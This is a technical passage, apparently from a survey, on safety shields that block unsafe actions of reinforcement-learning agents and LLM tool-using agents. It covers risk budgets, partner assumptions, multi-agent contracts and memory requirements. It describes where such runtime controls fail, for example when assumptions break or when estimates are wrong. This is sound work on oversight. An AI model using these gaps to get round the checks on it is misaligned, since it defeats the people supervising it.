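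The online version collects its log while the shield is running, but updates the shield only between episodes. Updating it during an episode would be unsafe, even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own. In the coin example, the updated shield would allow the risky action on the left in a run that goes left, and on the right in a run that goes right. An agent that always takes the risky action would then cause harm with probability 1.

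Heck and colleagues also construct memoryless shields, which decide from the plant state alone. In the three-step example with a limit of 0.2, such a shield can allow either the first risk or the second, but not both. But it needs less data, because a choice logged after one history counts for every history that reaches the same state.

### How much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. All four have a policy that avoids harm completely. The next table gives their results for agents trained only for reward, with a limit of 20%. Each entry shows the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The δ-shield limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount. A limit set as a multiple of the minimum risk would be useless here, because that minimum is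 zero.

| Plant | No shield | Classical | δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% | 12.5%, 74% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% | 15.5%, 92% |
| Drone, small grid | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% | 5.4%, 24% |
| Drone, large grid | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% | 0%, 16% |

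In the corridor, the agent stays within the limit without a shield, yet the classical shield blocks 98% of its choices. In the power-management problem and the small drone task, the agent exceeds the limit and the δ-shield blocks nothing. In the large drone task, the δ-shield does better than the safe shields, but this is not guaranteed. With a limit of 5% in that task, an agent that acted at random still caused harm with probability 10.1% under the δ-shield.

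The value of memory also varies. In the small drone task, the offline shield allows 66% of choices and the memoryless one 24%. In the power-management problem, the memoryless shield allows slightly more than the offline one, and when the agent acts at random and the limit is 5%, the memoryless shield allows 99% and the offline one 84%. The offline shields used a log of a million steps, but in most cases they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps. The pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the δ-shield.

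### Letting the agent divide a risk budget

The impossibility theorem assumes that a shield learns about the agent only from its choices on the current run. A different design makes the agent commit in advance to how much risk it will take after each possible outcome. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea for safety rules in temporal logic. Their shield stores the state of the rule's automaton and a number between 0 and 1, the violation budget. With every action, the agent also assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice under two conditions:

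- The expected value of the next budget is at most the current budget.
- Each assigned budget is at least an upper bound, computed in advance, on the probability of violation that the agent can still achieve from that state.

In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, and then take the risky action on the side with budget 1. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the expected budget would be 1. The shield permits both policies that are risky on only one side and excludes the one that is risky on both. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the stored budget contains information about the other branch. However, the agent has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act, and the memory contains a real number and not just finitely many states.

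The shield also allows for uncertainty about the plant's probabilities. Its algorithm uses samples to estimate an interval for each transition probability, and the first condition must hold for the worst probabilities within these intervals. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every agent that follows the shield stays within the limit. If the bounds on the achievable risk are also exact, the agent can earn at least as much reward under the shield as the best policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. When the shield has access only to a simplified version of the plant, this second guarantee holds only if each simplified history corresponds to a single real one.

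Samples alone cannot rule out a rare transition that has never occurred. The method therefore assumes the designer knows which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for every possible transition. The guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments.

The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required probability of safety throughout, while a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed it when samples were scarce. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. With somewhat more, the agent's reward was still low, but it approached the reward under a fully known plant as the samples increased. Each evaluation covered only 15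 episodes, too few to measure small probabilities of violation precisely, so the case for the robust shield rests mainly on the proof.

ProSh, a shield for agents without any model of the plant, stores only a running budget (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025, *PROSH*). Harm is a numerical cost, and the limit applies to its expected discounted sum. A neural network, the critic, learns to estimate the lowest achievable future cost after each action. The agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each. If the expected budget is too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate, with just enough probability to bring the expected budget down.

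Such mixing matters because the best policy may have to be random. In a small example with a cost limit of 0.5, the best policy takes a costly action half the time and earns an expected reward of 0.5. A classical shield would have to block that action completely.

The guarantee depends on the critic. If its estimates are wrong by at most Δ and future costs are discounted by a factor γ per step, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

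2Δ / (1 − γ),

provided that this budget covers the critic's estimate for the safest action. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 already adds 2 to the bound. *PROSH* also proves that the shield permits nearly optimal rewards as the critic's error vanishes, but only in plants without chance. In a random plant, a fixed formula based on the critic's estimates divides the budget among the possible next states, whereas the robust shield leaves this division to the agent. The fixed division may leave too little budget where a risk would be most worthwhile.

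ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training in two of six simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and after a few steps in two more. In the remaining two, where a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, ProSh's average cost was mostly acceptable, but some training runs exceeded the limit. PPO-Saute, a method that also adds a safety budget to the state, was safe in those two tasks but earned hardly any reward. In one of the other four tasks, which involves a hopping robot with a speed limit, PPO-Saute was safe and earned more reward than ProSh.

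## Cooperative partners and assumptions about their behaviour

An agent's surroundings often include people and machines that are neither hostile nor random. A warehouse robot, for example, shares its aisles with other robots that usually give way. The construction used for the water tank treats them all as the opponent, which can leave the shield with no action it can safely allow.

### A corridor with no winning state

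Suppose an agent carries parts back and forth through a narrow corridor that it shares with a partner. At each step it either tries to cross or waits, perhaps to charge its battery. If it tries, the partner decides whether to give way, and the event is "cross" if it does and "blocked" if it doesn't. A blocked agent backs out and loses a step. The rule is that the agent must never go three steps in a row without crossing.

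The plant has one state, and the rule's automaton counts the steps since the last crossing. The game therefore has states 0, 1 and 2 besides the violation state. In state 2, waiting or a blocked attempt to cross breaks the rule, so the backward search removes this state first. It then removes state 1, because waiting or a blocked attempt leads to state 2, and removes state 0 because both lead to state 1. The winning region is therefore empty, although the task is easy with a partner who usually gives way.

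### Adding an assumption to the rule

Under the assumption that the partner never blocks two attempts in a row, even if the agent waits between them, the agent gets through by its second attempt. The new specification requires the agent to follow the rule for as long as the partner satisfies the assumption. More precisely, for every *n*, if the first *n* events satisfy the assumption, they must also satisfy the rule.

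In the table, the first number of each state counts the steps since the last crossing, and the second counts the blocked attempts among them.

| State | After "try" | After "wait" | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (1, 0) | try, wait |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) or (2, 1) | (2, 0) | try |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) or assumption broken | (2, 1) | try, wait |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) or violation | violation | none |
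| (2, 1) | (0, 0) or assumption broken | violation | try |

Only (2, 0) is losing, so the winning region contains the other four states. After a wait, the agent must try at once, because the partner may still block it once. After a block, it may wait for a step, because the partner must let it through the next time it tries. In (2, 1), another block would break the rule and the assumption in the same step, but under the specification the agent isn't responsible for that.

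A specification written as a plain implication, "if the partner always keeps the assumption, the agent keeps the rule", would let the agent break the rule first and make the partner break the assumption later. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures a player. For safety rules, the step-by-step version prevents the agent from breaking the rule first. It still allows the agent to force a broken assumption and then ignore the rule, for instance by parking in the only bay where the partner could pull in. To exclude this, Bloem and colleagues describe swapping the roles and checking whether the partner can keep the assumption whatever the agent does. In the corridor it can, because it is always free to give way.

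### The memory cost of an assumption

The rule alone has three non-empty residuals, one for each value of the counter. The combined specification has six: five belong to the states in the table, and the sixth contains every continuation because the partner has already broken the assumption. In general, a rule with *N* non-empty residuals and an assumption with *M* combine into a specification with at most *NM* + 1. Here that limit is seven, but one combination never occurs because a block cannot occur in zero steps.

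The most permissive shield therefore needs six memory states in the worst plant instead of three. A shield that only has to be safe needs just one memory state without the assumption, because the rule's own residuals form a chain. It needs more with the assumption, because the residuals of (0, 0) and (1, 1) are then incomparable. The agent has more time left in (0, 0), but the partner has no blocks left in (1, 1).

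A plant with a junction makes this concrete. The agent reaches the junction either just after crossing or just after a block, and has two options:

- It can charge for two steps and then cross by a free route. This is safe after a crossing but breaks the rule after a block.
- It can try the corridor, where a failed attempt costs two further steps. This is safe after a block, when the partner has to give way, but not after a crossing.

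A safe shield needs at least two memory states because it must track which event came last. Two states are enough in every plant, even for a chromatic memory, because the memory only has to record whether the partner has blocked an attempt since the last crossing.

A particular plant may need less memory than the worst-case plant. In the original corridor, a shield with two memory states can allow exactly the safe actions in the table as long as the assumption holds. It records whether the agent has waited since its last crossing and allows one wait between crossings.

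### When the partner breaks the assumption

Once the partner has blocked two attempts in a row, the specification accepts every continuation. The most permissive shield must then allow everything, including waiting forever, even if the partner never misbehaves again. The water tank's shield has the same weakness if the inflow ever exceeds two litres a second. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes, which could stop serving every plane when the 100th arrives.

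The corridor's two-state shield gives more protection with less memory because it has no state in which it stops enforcing its own restriction. If the partner blocks *k* attempts between two crossings, the agent goes at most *k* + 1 steps without crossing. The original guarantee applies again from the next crossing, provided that the partner keeps the assumption from then on. Bloem and colleagues survey methods designed for such recovery. A *k*-resilient system, for example, keeps its guarantees despite up to *k* violations of the assumptions between sufficiently long periods without any.

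Another option is for the shield to enforce the rules whether or not the assumption holds, and to rely on the assumption only to keep its corrections few. The hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues are built to stop correcting a faulty design within *k* steps of an error. If a second error occurs during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its corrections.

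### Removing the opponent does not reduce the worst-case memory

For regular safety and regular reachability objectives, a fully cooperative partner does not reduce the chromatic memory needed in the worst case. Bouyer and colleagues show that a finite chromatic memory that suffices for such an objective in all finite plants without an opponent suffices in every plant.

For example, suppose the partner's response at the junction is fixed in advance, so that trying the corridor always leads to a block and then to endless waiting. That outcome is acceptable after an earlier block, because the second block breaks the assumption, but not after a crossing. The agent still needs two memory states even though it faces no opponent, because the right choice depends on what has already happened. As before, this assumes that a single strategy must work from two starting states, one for each history.

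The partner's hostility instead affects which problems have a solution and how much a shield can permit. The table below shows the differences in the corridor. Its memory column gives the memory the most permissive shield needs while the partner behaves as described.

| Partner | Is the start winning? | Waits allowed between crossings | Memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| may always block | no | no shield | no shield |
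| never blocks twice in a row | yes | 1 | 2 |
| always gives way | yes | 2 | 3 |

In this plant, the shield needs the most memory when the partner is most cooperative, because the shield has more harmless behaviour to permit and must count further before it intervenes.

### Computing the assumption

A designer can compute a suitable assumption rather than guess it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) starts from the states where the agent and its environment could satisfy the specification together, and forbids exactly the environment moves that leave this set. This gives a unique minimal safety assumption, which can be computed in polynomial time even if the full objective is a parity condition.

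In the corridor, the method only forbids the partner from blocking an attempt when the agent has already gone two steps without crossing. The partner may now block twice in a row if the agent has just crossed, and the agent may wait twice. This assumption also needs less memory than the handwritten one, "never block twice in a row". The rule's own counter shows when the new assumption applies, so the combined specification has four non-empty residuals instead of six. However, the partner can only comply if it knows how long the agent has gone without crossing. The handwritten assumption is stricter, but the partner can follow it by remembering only its own behaviour.

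Rules that require something to happen may also need assumptions about what the environment eventually does. Bloem and colleagues report that finding a smallest assumption of this kind is NP-hard. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) replaces minimality with three other requirements: the assumption must be sufficient for the agent to win, must be one the environment can fulfil whatever the agent does, and must not exclude any way of cooperating. The paper's algorithm finds such an assumption for parity games in polynomial time.

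### Doing as well as possible without a guarantee

Best-effort synthesis needs no guarantee about the partner's behaviour. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) defines a best-effort strategy as one that no other strategy strictly dominates. One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and at least one more.

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes what a best-effort strategy does after each history. If it can enforce the goal, it does so. If success depends on the environment, it acts so that it succeeds when the environment cooperates. If success is impossible, it takes any legal action. Best-effort strategies always exist, and if a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning strategies. Computing one takes doubly exponential time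 in the length of the goal in the worst case, the same as ordinary synthesis.

These papers cover goals for finite runs, but the definition also applies to the corridor. Under the rule alone, a best-effort agent must try in state 2, where waiting would make the violation certain. In states 0 and 1 it may try or wait. No strategy strictly dominates waiting twice before each attempt, although this seems careless because a single block then breaks the rule. The reason is that some conceivable partner gives way only to an agent that has waited twice, and under the definition this odd partner counts as much as a normal one. A shield that allows all best-effort actions therefore blocks only the third wait. It prevents the agent from breaking the rule by itself, but the partner can still break it by blocking an attempt.

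A dominant strategy meets a stronger requirement, doing at least as well as any other strategy against every environment. According to *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), every winning strategy is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort. The corridor has no dominant strategy, because another possible partner gives way only to an agent that has never waited.

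The more recent *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) considers agents that cannot guarantee all their objectives at once, and lets their strategies exploit how the environment has behaved so far. This could help in the corridor, where a partner's past behaviour predicts the next attempt better than a list of all conceivable partners does.

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, rank controllers by how much they rely on the environment. At the highest level, the system enforces both its own guarantees and the assumptions. At a lower level, it enforces the guarantees if the assumptions hold, and always leaves the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions. Lower still, it can enforce neither, but it keeps open some way for both to be satisfied together. They reduce 128 combinations of such requirements to 15 that differ in meaning. The synthesised controller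 always operates at the highest level it can enforce, and moves up if the environment helps. This prevents the coach's trick wherever the system has a more cooperative way to be correct.

### Shields for several agents

If the partner is another learning agent, it can have a shield too. Könighofer and colleagues describe two designs by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. In the first, one central shield checks the joint action of all agents, and in the second, several shields each monitor a subset of them. In both designs, a shield should correct as few agents as possible. A central shield can permit every safe combination of actions, but it has to observe and control all agents at each step.

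Separate shields can block good behaviour even when the rule needs no memory. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each shield guards against every choice by the other agent, both must block 1. The team then cannot choose the safe pair (1, 0), which may earn the highest reward. If the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first can safely choose either.

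Adalat and colleagues call such a set of commitments a contract. Each agent may rely on the others' commitments, which seems circular, so their algorithm checks the whole contract at once:

1. It tests whether the commitments together imply the shared safety rule.
2. It combines the plant with one automaton for each commitment.
3. It computes the states from which every agent can have its own non-empty list of actions, such that any combination of choices from these lists keeps all commitments and stays within this set of states.

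If the starting state is in this set, the agents can choose independently at every step. By induction on time, no commitment can be the first to fail, so the agents' circular reliance on each other's commitments is sound. Each state of the combined model consists of a plant state and one state from each automaton, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Each local shield must also be able to compute its own list from its agent's observations.

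One of their six test environments resembles the corridor. In a simulated warehouse, an unloaded robot must not stay in the way of a robot that carries a requested shelf. Whether a move clears the way depends on what the other robot does in the same step. In some situations no action is safe against every move the other robot could make, so the ordinary local shield has no action to allow. In this environment and two others, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rules, but shields with contracts could. Where ordinary local shields did exist, agents using contracts earned more reward and came close to the results of a central shield. In the largest cases the search examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390. The method can recover the best safe team behaviour only if one of the certified contracts permits it.

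Agents that cannot see each other also need memory to follow an agreed plan. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) turns such a plan into a small automaton for each agent. In one example, two blind agents must reach their targets without ever being in the same place at the same time. Their observations are all identical, so each local shield has to treat every branch of the plan as possible.

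Other recent work applies the idea to software agents. *VACS* (2026) builds shields for agents that reason together, and each agent's shield assumes that the other agents respect theirs. The guarantee covers only agents that act in synchronised rounds. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), each agent plays a best-effort strategy and assumes that the others do too. Here too, computing a strategy takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but checking an agent's actions against it afterwards takes time linear in the length of the history.

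### The case for assuming a hostile partner

A shield that works against a hostile partner also works against a careless, faulty or badly modelled one. The designer doesn't need to know which kind the agent will meet, or whether the partner's behaviour will change as it learns. Every other approach here guarantees safety only if some assumption about the partner holds. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explicitly defines which environments are compatible with a shield and guarantees safety only in those. Contracts are more reliable than most such assumptions because shields enforce them, but the proof fails if even one agent lacks its shield.

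An empty winning region is also useful because the designer learns before deployment that safety depends on the partner, and may be able to change the plant instead of trusting the partner. For example, the designer could add a bypass to the corridor that always takes two steps, with the agent crossing on the second. From states 0 and 1 the agent can now take the bypass in time, so both are winning against any partner. The most permissive shield lets the agent wait or try the corridor once after each crossing. If the agent has still not crossed, the shield sends it through the bypass.

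## Shields in published experiments and what they store

The earlier bounds apply to a shield's memory states. A shield also stores a table of allowed actions. In published experiments, this table is usually much larger than the memory, and most of the engineering work goes into computing or shrinking it.

### A water tank and a grid with bombs

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for their water tank in less than a second. Their full specification requires the valve to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The most permissive shield for this rule needs seven memory states. One is for the start of the run, and each of the two valve settings has three, which record whether the valve must keep that setting for two more seconds, one more second or no longer. The six states after the start, multiplied by about 100 water levels, give roughly the 602 states of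 their game. A shield that only has to be safe needs two memory states in the worst plant, the same number as for the simpler valve rule.

On a simulated tank, two standard learning algorithms found an optimal policy both with and without the shield, but they found it much sooner with the shield.

In another experiment, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid has to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without crashing or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The bomb rule has three non-empty residuals, for zero, one and two consecutive steps on a bomb, and the most permissive shield needs a memory state for each. Because the residuals form a chain, a safe shield needs only one memory state and can, for example, make the robot leave every bomb immediately. With an exact model of the grid, the synthesis took two seconds. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and a robot trained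 with large penalties instead of a shield never reached the maximum reward.

In this experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield checks actions after the robot chooses them. The robot ranks up to three actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. The robot can then update its estimates for up to four actions in a single step: the three it ranked and the one the shield chose instead. On a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the robot that submitted three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the optimal path.

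### Why the learner may need the memory state

Suppose the learning agent in the water tank observes only the water level. When it chooses "close" at 50 litres, the valve sometimes closes, but if the valve has only just opened, the shield replaces "close" with "open". The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it averages over them when it should treat them differently. Showing the agent a list of allowed actions helps only in part, because the list doesn't show how long the current restriction will last.

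Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner observes the shield's state as well as the plant's. The plant and the shield together then form an ordinary Markov decision process, so any learning algorithm that converges on such processes also converges under the shield. If the shield picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities must not change over time. Safety doesn't depend on these conditions, since the shield blocks the same actions whatever the learner observes.

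The learner does not need the shield's state if the rule only forbids certain plant states and the last observation determines the state of the model. The shield then needs only one memory state. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a case close to this in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The allowed actions depended on depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board. The learner's only input was the screen, and the shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's score.

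A smaller memory also helps the learner. An agent that stores one value for each combination of water level, memory state and action needs less than a third as many values with two memory states as with seven. But the shield with two memory states blocks some harmless actions, which may reduce the agent's reward.

### Correcting a circuit without a model of its surroundings

The hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues have no plant model. They read a circuit's inputs and outputs, allow for any next input, and correct a wrong output in the same step. Such a shield could keep a valve open for three seconds but not keep a tank from overflowing, because it has no model of how the valve affects the tank's level.

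Bloem and colleagues call these shields *k*-stabilizing because their corrections stop within *k* steps unless a second error occurs in that time. After a correction, the shield cannot determine which output was intended. Suppose the farm road has green and the traffic-light controller then gives green to both roads. The intended output may have been to leave the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield picks one of these outputs but tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. It treats a later output as a second error only if no remaining possibility allows it.

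This requires the shield to remember a set of automaton states. The traffic-light rules have three non-empty residuals, for highway green, farm road green and both red, and the construction produces six sets. The construction combines these sets with a counter from 0 to *k* and adds a state for the fail-safe mode. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the automaton, and Bloem and colleagues' bound on synthesis time also grows exponentially.

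Some rules have no *k*-stabilizing shield for any *k*. In one example, a circuit with two output signals must either always send the first without the second, or never send the first. If the circuit begins by sending both, the shield must choose one of these behaviours. If the circuit then follows the other forever, the shield has to correct it at every step.

For the traffic-light rules, the tool by Bloem and colleagues produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield had 41 logic gates and five one-bit latches for memory. Five latches can distinguish 32 states, but most of these are unreachable or equivalent, and the paper's diagram of the shield has only three. No shield for these rules can use fewer than three states, because a shield that treated two residuals as the same would either change the output of a faultless circuit or let a violation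 through. Without the third rule, which concerns the order of the lights, the shield needs three gates and no latches.

Other circuits in the tests by Bloem and colleagues are larger than the rules require. The read/send rule, one of the common patterns they tried, has two non-empty residuals, which fit into one latch, but the tool used two latches. The automaton for the rule that something must happen within 256 steps has 259 states, which fit into nine latches, but the tool used 18. They say they had not optimised the tool for size.

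Synthesis time depends on more than the number of states. For an arbiter, which decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection, synthesis took 0.1 seconds for a set of rules with 12 automaton states and 242 seconds for another with 18. It did not finish within an hour for a third set, which had 17 states but twice as many output signals as the first.

The tests also show how a circuit behaves after a correction. One arbiter rule forbids any new access until a locked burst of four transfers has ended. Bloem and colleagues built in an error that made the arbiter miscount and start the next burst too early. The shield blocked this start, but the arbiter continued as if the burst had begun. The shield's and arbiter's outputs matched again once the arbiter had finished counting the blocked burst.

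### Computing the table during the run

A table with an entry for every plant state can be too large to compute or store. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the learning agent's snake must not collide with its opponent. This rule only forbids certain plant states, so one memory state is enough. But each plant state includes the positions of both snakes, and the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the snakes' length.

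The agent only has to decide at corners and crossings. While its snake moves along a corridor, the shield prepares the next decision:

1. It builds a small Markov decision process with everything that can happen until the end of the corridor and for a fixed number of steps afterwards, called the horizon. The opponent's choices follow a given probability model.
2. For each corridor that the agent could enter next, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon.
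3. It blocks the corridors whose risk is too high compared with the safest one, using the same test as the δ-shield.

If the opponent turns into a new corridor in the meantime, the shield can update its result with this information.

For horizons of up to 17 steps, no computation took longer than a second. The time grew exponentially with the horizon and reached minutes in the worst case for horizons close to 30. The length of the snakes had little effect on it. For comparison, the paper cites a full table for a similar game with a horizon of 10, which took about six hours to compute. With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent lost no games through collisions during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, while an unshielded agent won about 54%.

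The shield ignores dangers beyond its horizon, and because its risk limit is relative to the safest option, it allows high risk when every option is risky. Könighofer and colleagues add in their 2022 survey that the method has no guaranteed bound on computing time. It therefore suits agents that do not have to decide at every step and can wait safely if the shield is late.

An online shield removes the table, but to enforce a rule about the order of events it would still need the automaton's state, because each computation has to start from the right pair of plant state and memory state.

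### Compressing the table

Many current tools still compute the whole table. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that calculates the risk of every action in every state of its model. In one of its grid worlds, agents with a shield learned early to reach the goal and rarely slipped into lava. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal, but kept slipping into lava throughout training.

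Other researchers compress the table after computing it. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) builds shields for plants with continuous quantities such as position and speed. The tool divides the state space into a grid of cells, solves a safety game on them, and merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger boxes. It stores the boxes and their allowed actions in a decision tree, which finds the right box through a series of comparisons, such as whether the speed is below some value.

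Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also use decision trees in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mainly so that people can understand the shield. Their trees can test quantities that a designer supplies, such as the distance to the nearest car. In the table below, the first four rows come from Brorholt and colleagues and the rest from Rieder and colleagues.

| Plant | Table entries | After compression |
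|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 boxes |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 boxes |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 boxes |
| Water tank, simplified | 168 | 24 boxes |
| Motorway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 tree nodes |
| Motorway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 tree nodes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 tree nodes |

In the first experiment, a player has to hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. Computing the shield took 218 seconds. Compressing it took another 53 seconds and did not change which actions it allows. An agent trained only to save effort never hit the ball. Under the shield, the trained agent hit it about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never stopped in 10,000 test runs. These runs provide a check on the shield, because the tool finds the possible moves between cells by simulation and may miss a rare one.

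The choice of variables can matter more than the compression. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by energy and speed instead of height and speed, a grid of only 1,300 cells was enough, and the tool merged these into 79 boxes.

Even 555 nodes are hard to read, so Rieder and colleagues split the explanation. For the three-lane motorway, a first tree with 57 nodes classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. A second tree, with 45 nodes on average, shows which actions the shield allows in that class of situation. If somebody asks why the shield blocks an action, the program displays likely sequences of events leading from that action to a violation. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

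All the rules in the table forbid particular plant states, so these shields need only one memory state. For a rule about the order of events, a decision tree could treat the memory state as another variable and merge entries wherever the memory state makes no difference. This compression would not reduce the number of memory states, because the shield would still have to update its memory correctly at every step.

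If inputs and outputs are arbitrary numbers, no finite table can list them all. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) replaces each numerical condition in a rule with a true-or-false variable and builds a finite controller for these variables. During the run, a solver finds numbers that fit the controller's output. This step took 0.16 milliseconds on average over 13 specifications, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method.

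One of their examples has an input *x* and an output *y*. If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9, and otherwise the current *y* must be at most *x*. The most permissive shield needs two memory states because it has to store whether the previous *x* was below 10. A safe shield needs only one, since it can always output 10. Rodríguez and colleagues note that designers usually do not compute the most permissive shield for such rules because it takes too long. These designers also give up harmless behaviour, but they do so to save computing time rather than memory.

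### Rules for agents that call tools

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for rules that constrain agents built on language models. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction above a certain amount, the program asks the user to confirm it before it goes through. This rule needs only one memory state if the program holds the call until the user answers, because the amount is part of the call.

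Memory becomes necessary when permission depends on earlier calls, as in the rules that Agent-C and the system by Xiao and colleagues enforce. The following illustrative rule set for a customer-service agent combines two rules from earlier sections with a version of the confirmation rule:

- The agent must not send messages after reading a confidential file.
- It must not issue refunds before an approval.
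- It must not make payments before a confirmation.

Each rule has two non-empty residuals. The rules concern different events, so all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations are different, and the most permissive shield needs eight memory states. Each combination corresponds to the subset of {send, refund, pay} that the agent may currently do. One residual contains another exactly when its set of permitted actions contains the other's. The largest antichains have three members, such as {send}, {refund} and {pay}, so a safe shield with a plant-specific memory needs three states in the worst plant.

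A chromatic memory needs four states. Four are enough because the memory can record the permissions for any two of the three actions and assume that the third is forbidden unless the plant state rules this out.

To see that three are not enough, note that the three sets with one permission would each need their own memory state, and so would the three sets with two. Each memory state would therefore occur with exactly one set of either kind. The state for {send} would also occur with {send, refund} or {send, pay}. Suppose it is {send, refund}, since the other case is the same with refunds and payments exchanged. The argument then follows two events:

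1. Reading the file removes the permission to send. This leaves no permissions in one case and {refund} in the other, so both must occur with the memory state for {refund}. Among the sets with two permissions, that state can only occur with {refund, pay}.
2. A confirmation then adds the permission to pay, which gives {pay} and {refund, pay}. These must also share a memory state. But {refund, pay} occurs only with the state for {refund}, and {pay} and {refund} are incomparable.

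Reducing the shield from eight states to four saves one bit of memory, but a shield that doesn't record approvals never allows a refund in a plant where the agent can always do something harmless. For rule sets like this one, the most permissive shield is the better choice. Its memory becomes large only when the rules refer to many individual items, as with the ten files in the earlier example.

### Late and incomplete observations

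So far the shield has observed the plant state at every step. If observations arrive late, it must also store the agent's actions since the last observed state. Suppose the water level reading is two seconds old under the original valve rule, which only requires an open valve to stay open for three seconds. If the valve has been closed for both seconds, the level cannot have risen, and the shield can still allow "open" at a reading of 93 litres. If the valve was open during the first of the two seconds, the level may be two litres higher than the reading, so the limit is 91 litres. The memory state "Closed" is no longer enough, because it does not record when the valve closed.

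With *m* actions and a delay of *d* steps, the shield can store the rule's automaton state at the last observation and the *d* actions taken since then. The delay therefore multiplies the number of memory states by at most *m*^*d*. For the tank, this factor is at most four.

If the shield can never observe part of the plant state, it has to store the set of all pairs of plant state and automaton state that fit its observations. With *n* pairs, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the memory depends on the size of the plant and is no longer limited by the rule's automaton. Exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable, as in the games of Raju and colleagues described earlier. Bloem and colleagues use the same construction for uncertainty about a circuit's intended behavior, which is why three automaton states became six sets.

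A shield with a large memory can still be fast. The shields that Heck and colleagues update between episodes have no limit on their memory, yet they answered more than 700 queries per second even for the largest model and the largest shield.

### Whether anyone has minimised a shield exactly

None of these experiments searched for the smallest memory of a safe shield. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues optionally removes unreachable states but does not merge the others. The traffic-light shield's three-state behaviour is as small as possible, but its circuit has more latches than it needs. In practice, the closest work to exact minimisation is in supervisory control, where the size of Su and Wonham's reduced supervisors often matched their lower bound. The SAT-based program by Bouyer and colleagues finds a smallest safe chromatic memory, but Vandenhove demonstrates it on an abstract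 rule without a plant or a learning agent.

The compressed tables are not guaranteed to be minimal either. Brorholt and colleagues merge cells greedily and note that their algorithm can miss even a local optimum. They mention enumeration methods that find the smallest decision tree for a fixed set of comparisons, but do not use them.

In most of these experiments the shield needed no memory, because the rule only forbade certain plant states. The exception is the water tank, where a safe shield with two memory states would reduce the table from about 600 rows to about 200. Alshiekh and colleagues tested only the most permissive shield, so their results do not show how much reward the agent would lose under the smaller one.
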